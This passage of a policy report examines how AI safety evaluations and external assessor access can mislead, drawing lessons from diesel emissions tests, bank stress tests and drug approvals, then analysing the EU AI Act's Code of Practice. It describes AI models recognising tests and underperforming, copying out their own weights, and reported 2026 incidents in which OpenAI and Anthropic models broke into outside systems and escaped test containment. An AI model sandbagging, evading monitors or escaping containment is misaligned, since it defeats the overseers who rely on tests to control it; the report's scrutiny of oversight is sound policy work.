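OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

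This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. The lack of standards can't fully explain the restrictions, because Anthropic had no standard to follow when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could fairly answer that Anthropic gave that access to only one of its evaluators. A narrow study can also find more than a broad one in the area it covers, and METR will have checkpoints and records from a training run that outsiders don't normally see.

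Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, and praises the choice of evaluators. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement it signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot is a step towards that pledge and not a retreat from it.

### Can readers tell what the evaluators didn't examine?

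Readers may learn little from an independent evaluation, as an earlier exercise shows. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. A reader therefore couldn't know whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

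Apollo has obtained better terms. Its two reports will state the limits of its work, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms for using what employees say are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens the report. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might never learn that a monitor had been switched off.

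METR can give readers a similar warning because it has the right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions. SecureBio's position is weaker because if Anthropic refused to approve SecureBio's review, readers would have no report to check for gaps, though they might notice that a review Anthropic had announced never appeared.

In September OpenAI published principles for its outside assessors, in which it asks for time to fix a problem before evaluators publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the model is already in use, the public keeps relying on the earlier, more favourable results until the fix is ready. A report could address this by giving the date the evaluators told the developer about the problem.

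The hardest gaps to disclose are the ones an evaluator doesn't know about. Apollo can list the questions it failed to answer and the documents OpenAI refused to hand over, but not a document that nobody mentioned. An evaluator who can read internal messages might come across an engineer's complaint about a test by accident. One who speaks only to approved staff would have to guess that the complaint exists and ask the right person about it. In its October proposal, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would also help evaluators learn of problems they didn't know to ask about. If a developer refuses these interviews, the evaluator should say so next to the report's conclusions, because a reader who finds no complaints from employees needs to know whether the employees were free to make any.

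## How have regulators in other industries dealt with misleading tests?

Tests misled regulators long before anyone tested AI. Cars, banks and medicines have passed official tests and then performed much worse in practice than the results suggested. Regulators in each industry later changed the rules, and some of those changes have been in place long enough to judge.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

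European law limits how much nitrogen oxide, an air pollutant, a car may emit. Under the Euro 6 standard, introduced in 2014, the limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. To show that a new model met the limit, manufacturers used to run it through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory.

Software can easily recognise a fixed test sequence. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the emissions test and ran the cars in a cleaner mode during it than on the road. This was a kind of evaluation awareness, though Volkswagen's engineers had built it in deliberately. European law already banned such "defeat devices", but the ban achieved little while regulators approved cars using only the test that the devices were designed to cheat.

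The laboratory test would have been a poor guide even without cheating, because the driving sequence it used no longer resembled normal driving. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports that most of the older diesel cars it measured on the road emitted up to several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Two grams would be 25 times the Euro 6 limit.

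Officials had known about the gap for years. The Joint Research Centre's tests had pointed to it since 2012, and the Commission had set up a working group on a road test in January 2011. But new models did not have to pass one until September 2017. In that test, a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. Routes and traffic vary, so software can't detect the test by recognising a familiar sequence. Models must also pass an improved version of the laboratory test.

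### The conformity factor

Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the Commission let cars exceed the Euro 6 limit on the road by a set amount. Regulators multiply the Euro 6 limit by a "conformity factor" to get the road limit. The Euro 6 limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, so with a factor of 2.1, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road and still pass.

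| Stage | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesel cars (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 2.1 | 168 |
| Second stage, as adopted in 2016 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Second stage, as applied from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Since September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor allowed for more than measurement error. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) explains that the two stages were meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually, and that only the second would require cars to meet the full limit, plus a margin for the measuring equipment. *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation*, a brief by the clean transport research group ICCT, objects that the two factors rose from 1.6 to 2.1 and from 1.2 to 1.5 before adoption, even though some diesel cars on sale already had low emissions on the road.

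The part that did allow for measurement error shrank as evidence came in. The Joint Research Centre reviewed more than 550 tests and found that the margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. After another review, the Commission cut it to 0.10, which it could do because researchers could measure the portable equipment's error.

The conformity factor gives the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the equipment can be wrong by 10% in either direction. A car that measures 88 passes, though it might really emit anything from 80 to 98. To be confident that every car that passes emits no more than 80, regulators would need a safety margin in the opposite direction, failing any car that measures above 72. The conformity factor is defensible for exhaust gas because a car that emits slightly too much does limited damage. It would be a bad model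 for a test of whether an AI system can help build a biological weapon, because the less accurate the test, the more dangerous the systems it would let through.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court because they wanted to be able to keep polluting cars off their streets, including cars that had passed the road test. In 2018 the General Court, the lower of the European Union's two main courts, ruled for the cities. *Press Release No 198/18* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the limit was an essential part of a law that the Commission could implement but not amend. The court also said that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it "impossible to know whether the Euro 6 standard is complied with". A car that passes at 168 might emit 80 or twice as much, so a pass gives false assurance to anyone who takes it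 as proof that the car meets the Euro 6 limit.

The European Commission responded by proposing to write the factors into the main law, so that its lack of power to change the limit would no longer matter. The European Parliament wanted to end the factors by 30 September 2022, and a note by the Council of the European Union (2020) records that the two sides failed to agree on this. An adviser to the Court of Justice, the higher court, sided with the cities in 2021, as Agence Europe's *Dieselgate* reports. But in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the 2018 ruling aside on other grounds, without deciding whether the Commission could loosen the limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) says that the cities had no right to sue because the regulation did not directly concern them, partly because it did not stop them from restricting local traffic.

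### Did road testing work?

Road testing greatly reduced emissions. The Joint Research Centre has measured 117 cars on the road since 2015, and all of the roughly 90 that needed a road test for approval met the road limit. By the rule of three, 90 passes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3%, and the Centre had helped to develop the test it was judging. But neither point can explain such a large difference from the older diesels.

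A road-test result applies only to the conditions in the test rules, which limit temperature, altitude and driving style. The original temperature range was −7°C to 35°C (ICCT, 2022), and later versions raised the upper limit to 38°C. A car that pollutes heavily at −10°C could pass every test. Regulators have widened the range of conditions in which a manufacturer must control emissions, but that range is still limited.

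Later rules therefore also help people find problems after approval. Engines sometimes switch to an "auxiliary" strategy that changes how they control emissions, for instance to protect a part in extreme cold. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires manufacturers to fit newer models with an indicator that shows when this happens, and to give testers enough documentation to tell whether high readings could come from a defeat device. Qualified outside groups may test cars already in use.

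Euro 7, the next standard, has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026 and will generally cover all new cars a year later, according to Libnanews' *Euro 7*. It leaves the diesel limit at 80 milligrams. The main change is that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) requires on-board monitoring, in which sensors track a car's emissions as it drives and warn the owner when something needs repair. Authorities will also be able to receive the readings, even wirelessly, according to Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026). As long as the sensors work and nobody tampers with them, they will record emissions in situations that no test designer thought of. It is too early to know how well this will work.

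### The stress test that Irish banks passed

In a bank stress test, supervisors describe an imaginary crisis, estimate how much each bank would lose in it, and check how much capital would remain. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors tested 91 banks. A bank passed if its main loss-absorbing capital, called Tier 1 capital, stayed at or above 6% of its risk-weighted assets.

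The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Press release on the results of the 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2010) explains that the European Union's finance ministers ordered the exercise. The committee ran it with the European Central Bank, the European Commission and national supervisors. In the worst scenario, Europe went back into recession, government bonds lost value, and output after two years was three percentage points below the official forecast. But banks had to count losses only on the government bonds they held for trading, not on the much larger amounts they planned to keep. In effect, the test assumed that no European government would default. It also did not test whether a bank could run out of cash.

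Finance ministers would have found it awkward to order a test that assumed one of their own governments would default. They also hoped to calm investors. CEBS described the aim as providing information for policy, but Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010) says the results were meant to show investors that banks did not need more capital. Supervisors who want to reassure people have a reason to choose a mild scenario, and a severe one can start the panic they fear.

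Only seven banks failed the EU-wide stress tests, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reports that analysts had expected a shortfall of up to €90 billion. Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, passed, and their shares rose on the next trading day. By the end of November, both were waiting for a bailout from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund.

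AIB passed the European stress tests on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year, according to RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests*. The Irish Times reported that it cleared the pass mark by €352 million. If the whole €7.4 billion counted towards the ratio, AIB would have been about €7 billion short without it, twice the combined shortfall of the seven banks that failed. Supervisors did not hide the assumption, but someone told only that AIB had passed would not have known about it. The tests also left out the danger that depositors and lenders would pull their money out of Irish banks, which they did that autumn.

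### What later stress tests changed

The European Banking Authority replaced CEBS and ran the next test in 2011. The test used a stricter definition of capital, Core Tier 1, as the EBA's result sheet for AIB shows. Banks also had to disclose how much government debt they held, which an Irish minister welcomed in a statement on MerrionStreet, the government's news service. This kind of disclosure is useful because readers no longer have to accept the tester's assumptions. An investor who thought the official scenario was too mild could now assume a default and work out the losses independently.

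The pass mark was still unreliable in 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July and needed a government rescue that October. The three Irish banks in the test also passed, again partly on the basis of capital they were still raising, though this time the rescue programme was already under way.

The authority later stopped labelling results as passes or failures. In its 2016 test, AIB's core capital ratio fell to 4.3% in the adverse scenario and Bank of Ireland's to 6.1%. The Irish Times noted that markets and regulators would normally expect at least 5.5%. Without the labels, readers still applied their own thresholds, but they had to look at the ratios to do so. The change also let national supervisors use a weak result to ask a bank for more capital without first declaring that it had failed.

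### Capital buffers

A stress test can't include every crisis, so bank rules also require an amount of capital that doesn't depend on the test's scenario. Basel III, an international agreement regulators reached in late 2010, sets a minimum and adds a buffer that a bank may use up in bad times.

A bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones, must hold at least €4.5 billion in core capital, plus a standard buffer of €2.5 billion. Suppose its stress test covers only a recession and predicts a loss of €1 billion, but the bank then loses €2.4 billion through a fraud that nobody had considered. It still has €4.6 billion, just above the minimum, and can stay open. Until it rebuilds the buffer, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

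The stress test was wrong about both the cause and the size of the loss, but the bank survived anyway. A euro of capital absorbs a loss from fraud as well as one from a recession, so regulators don't have to predict which will happen. A bank with an excellent stress test result must still hold the standard buffer. If a good result exempted it, one badly chosen test scenario would remove the protection of both the test and the buffer.

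Somebody has to choose the size of a capital buffer, and it can be too small. Losses like those of the Irish banks would have exceeded a buffer of 2.5%. Banks also object that capital is expensive and leaves them less able to lend. And a buffer doesn't provide the cash a bank needs if its depositors all withdraw their money in the same week, which is why Basel III added separate requirements for liquid assets.

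### Medicines approved on a substitute measure

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials show that it helps patients, for instance by letting them live longer. These trials can take years. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance* describes how the agency created a faster route, called accelerated approval, in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. This route allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours. The manufacturer usually then has to run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients actually benefit.

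A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, like a proxy task in an AI evaluation, and it can fail in the same way. A drug may shrink tumours for a few months without helping patients live longer, because the cancer returns or the side effects do as much harm as the tumour. Unlike most AI developers, the FDA treats the proxy as unproven and requires someone to check it.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval. It covered 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), manufacturers had withdrawn 22% of them, and trials were still running for 15% after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had converted the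 other 63% to regular approval. AACR also reports that only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA therefore converted 29 approvals, of which at most 20 had shown a benefit, so at least nine became regular approvals without one.

Even the 43% may be too high. According to OncLive, the researchers had to use whatever survival and quality-of-life data were available for seven drugs with unfinished trials. But a drug that has not shown a benefit within five years may still have one, since survival can be hard to compare when patients in the control group later switch to the new drug.

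The confirmatory trials often used another surrogate endpoint. Liu and colleagues found that, of 48 cancer approvals the FDA converted to regular approval, 19 were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse), and seven on whether tumours responded to treatment. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Some patients value a delay in the disease for its own sake, but a delay doesn't confirm that they will live longer. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 61% of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, every confirmatory trial used surrogate endpoints.

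### How long did confirmation take?

The FDA had allowed a median of 49 months for the trials of those 38 drugs. Some deadlines were much longer, such as the nine years that the manufacturer of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, had according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) point out in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* that manufacturers sometimes miss their deadlines. A company has a strong reason to finish a trial when it can't sell the drug until then, but much less reason to hurry once it can sell the drug and the trial might end those sales.

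For drugs that treat diseases other than cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* estimates a median of 39.4 months from accelerated approval to the end of the trial required to confirm that the drug works. Nine of the 86 required trials failed to confirm this. These nine trials concerned eight approved uses, and other trials later supported three of them. Only one of the eight uses was withdrawn because of a failed trial, and that took 136 months.

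AACR reports that between 2013 and 2017 the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, so patients and doctors waited longer to learn that a drug worked.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA must set the trial's conditions by the time it grants approval, and manufacturers must report on progress about every six months. If the trial fails, or the manufacturer doesn't pursue it properly, the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

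*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished faster if they had begun before approval. That doesn't prove the early start was the reason, because companies may start sooner on the drugs they have most faith in. It is still hard to say whether the reform has worked. With the old median allowance of 49 months, the trial for a drug approved in the month the law passed would not be due until January 2027. The law gives the FDA more power over when a trial happens but doesn't require the trial to measure survival, so a prompt trial that measures something else could still leave doctors with false assurance.

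### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Regulators discovered all three problems by comparing a passed test with what happened later. They measured exhaust on the road, watched banks run out of money and counted how many patients were still alive. There is no such record for the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as a pandemic. Europe could improve its emissions test after finding that cars were dirtier on the road, but a regulator can't plan to wait for a pandemic before improving an AI evaluation.

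The older industries also had better measures. Scientists agree on what a milligram of nitrogen oxide is, and doctors agree on what a month of life is. The Joint Research Centre could quantify the error in its equipment by comparing its readings with more accurate ones. AI evaluators often lack a more accurate measurement to compare theirs with. METR's estimates for a single model ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it counted cheating, and a conformity factor can't correct for a disagreement about what the test measures. A default safeguard like a capital buffer needs less precision, though someone would still have to decide how much protection is enough.

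AI products also change much faster. Europe took more than six years to go from a working group on road tests to a binding road test, and a typical confirmatory trial takes more than three years. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If regulators gave an AI system provisional permission, they would need further evidence within weeks, or the model would be replaced before they knew whether they should have approved it.

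Deception also works differently in the two cases. Volkswagen's engineers knew about their defeat device, so a large enough fine could have given the company a reason not to install it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A fine would still give the developer a reason to look for that behaviour, but the developer might look carefully and still miss it.

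## What does European Union law require beyond testing?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Several clauses require developers to allow for mistakes in their tests, but others let them skip precautions because of a test result.

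### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Because the presumption depends on computing power, a low test score doesn't by itself exempt a developer from Article 55. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

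Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article doesn't specify how hard evaluators have to try or how much risk is acceptable.

Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies either way. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes that the Commission's AI Office expects companies to have signed or to comply in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

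A signatory can cite the Code when the AI Office asks how it complies with the Act. But according to the Code's opening objectives, following it isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow every measure and still break Article 55. A company could also comply with Article 55 without signing the Code.

### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decide how to use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin when they apply these criteria. It has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

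- The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because of "under-elicitation".
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

This margin makes the threshold stricter, unlike Europe's conformity factor for diesel cars, which let a car pass with a reading above the limit. Suppose a dangerous tier begins at a 50% success rate on some set of tasks, and the developer sets a margin of 15 percentage points. A model that succeeds 40% of the time then counts as having reached the tier, and the developer has to apply that tier's protections.

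Measure 4.1 also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could matter a lot if the AI Office takes it seriously. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with better tools, so a developer that relies on a similar test would struggle to defend a margin of 15 points. But the Code gives no number or formula, so two companies with identical scores could choose very different margins.

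Each signatory has to justify its choice in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office for each model. Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain why the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". For example, a developer might write that its conclusion depends on the model being unable to work unsupervised for more than a day. If someone later builds a tool that lets the model work unsupervised for a week, the developer can't easily claim that its conclusion still stands.

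The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires (Measure 7.7). The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2), so outsiders may never learn how large a margin was.

Before the Code, Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections without strong evidence of danger, which worked like a wide margin. This kind of margin isn't expressed as a number, which suits tests too crude to produce a meaningful one. But this was one decision about one model, so outsiders can't tell from it how Anthropic will treat the next doubtful result.

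### How hard evaluators have to try

Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios of concern. They must also test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use. Matching misuse actors is close to the right standard for misuse, but it is less helpful for a system that might cause harm on its own, because there is no attacker to match.

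The Code also covers evaluation awareness. Its glossary gives detecting a test and underperforming on it as an example of deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of such behaviour. This duty requires an effort, not a particular result, because nobody can yet measure how much of the risk remains. Signatories must also ensure that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the two settings differ.

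Measure 7.3 lets the AI Office look at some of the evidence directly. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples without a failure provide almost no information about how often the model fails, since its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. But an official who reads them might notice that the questions were too easy, or that an output included a remark about being tested. The AI Office can then ask for a larger sample.

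### After release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and lists ways to do it, such as collecting user feedback, paying bug bounties and watching for known malware. It also requires them to give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safety protections. These evaluators can catch problems that testing before release missed. Signatories normally can't block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

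Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The grounds include new tools, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old ones. A company that cleared its model with weak elicitation would therefore have to revisit its conclusions if a competitor showed that a better method tripled the score. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

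Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office if a model directly or indirectly led to serious harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

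The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that discovers a hack four months late can still report it on time. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check sources such as media and police reports, but this only helps once somebody else has noticed the harm.

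### Where the Code relies on tests

Developers write their own acceptance criteria. They choose the risk tiers, which must be measurable, and decide how much danger each one represents. They have to justify these choices to the AI Office, but a company could still set its most worrying tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The requirement that tiers be measurable also favours dangers that are easy to test.

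Much of the protection then depends on the tiers, because Measure 1.1 has a signatory describe which safeguards it would need at each one. Measure 5.1 gives examples, such as filtering a model's output or limiting access to vetted users, but doesn't make any compulsory. If a developer concludes from its tests that a model's risk is acceptable without an output filter, the Code doesn't require one. A clean result can therefore still lead a developer to leave out a safeguard that the model needs, though the margin and the duties after release make that mistake easier to catch.

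The Code's security requirements depend less on test results, and they come closer to a default safeguard than anything else in the Code. Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 list protections such as encryption, strict control over who can reach the model's weights, and sandboxes (isolated environments) that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Signatories can replace a listed protection only with one that achieves the same objective. They can phase the protections in as a model becomes more capable, and a model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

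The biggest concession to testing is in Appendix 2, which covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give independent evaluators access after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

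This makes sense for a minor update, because evaluators are scarce and repeating months of work on a nearly identical model would waste their time. But a good result on a quick test can then exempt a model from the more demanding one. If a new model recognised the quick benchmarks and underperformed on them, it could look similar to its predecessor and never be tested by an outside evaluator. Appendix 2 does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty such as measurement error, but again it does not specify how wide.

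A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can also serve as a reference model without having gone through the full risk assessment, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. By then, the developer may already have replaced the model with a newer one.

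### Does the Code require outside evaluators?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, but it does not require outsiders to do any of it. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts to test their models, ECO reports. That is roughly true for companies that signed the Code, but it leaves out the exceptions.

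Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for similarly safe models. The second is for developers that looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. These developers may continue without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

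So signatories must use outside evaluators under certain conditions. A company that hasn't signed has no explicit duty to use them, but it still has to convince the AI Office that its own approach satisfies Article 55.

The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work. The text also doesn't cover cases where evaluators apply but reject the developer's terms. Measure 7.4 offers some protection by requiring a signatory that used no outside evaluator to explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for an exception. A signatory that did use outside evaluators must give them adequate access and time. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

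### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

Public benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, so a developer might hope to satisfy much of the Code with them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether six well-known benchmarks test for the dangers the Code lists. The six contain 194,955 questions, nearly 60% of them from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort every question by the capabilities and tendencies it tests. Human experts separately labelled 597 questions, and the model's labels mostly matched theirs.

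| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Hacking ability | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to operate autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to automate AI research | 0 |

The three zeros concern abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. A developer could run all six benchmarks, truthfully report nearly 200,000 test questions, and still have learned nothing about these abilities. Prandi and colleagues add up related categories to count 844 questions as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of these are about misalignment. Most of those 813 are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model that answers them correctly could still lie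 to its developers.

The study doesn't show that developers never test for these abilities. It covers six general benchmarks and leaves out coding tests, although a model needs to code well to automate AI research. It also leaves out a SecureBio benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the study's survey of company documents. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but they argue, fairly, that these evaluations are not part of a standard system of public accountability.

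The exact counts are also less certain than they look. If none of the 597 questions that humans labelled were about evading oversight, the comparison can't show how often the AI model would miss such a question. That hardly affects the main conclusion, because a general knowledge exam is unlikely to contain many. Counting questions is also a crude measure of coverage. One long exercise in which a model could switch off its own monitoring would reveal more about evading oversight than a thousand multiple-choice questions on the subject.

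The number can also overstate coverage. In the study, 88% of all the questions count as relevant to harmful manipulation because the category includes questions about false statements and bias. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. A regulator who saw only the 88% figure might think that developers test thoroughly for this danger.

Newer collections have begun to fill the gap. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers benchmark results relevant to the Code and includes loss-of-control scenarios. It also shows which results are missing and warns that people can easily read too much into combined scores.

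### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order developers to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

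With these powers, the AI Office doesn't have to accept a developer's test results as they stand, but how many it can check depends on its staff. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The article describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

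In October the Commission began looking into the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. They replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

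By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone over the incidents, although some news reports were already describing an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

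If the Commission goes ahead, it will first have to show that the Act applies. The models broke into other companies' systems during tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happens during testing. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. The Code asks signatories to manage risks during development as well, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. According to Bloomberg, the Act has exemptions for research, though the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

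A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a narrower answer. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could run a dangerous test behind weak containment without breaking the Act as long as the model stayed inside, and the AI Office could act only after containment failed.

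## What do United States laws and agreements require beyond testing?

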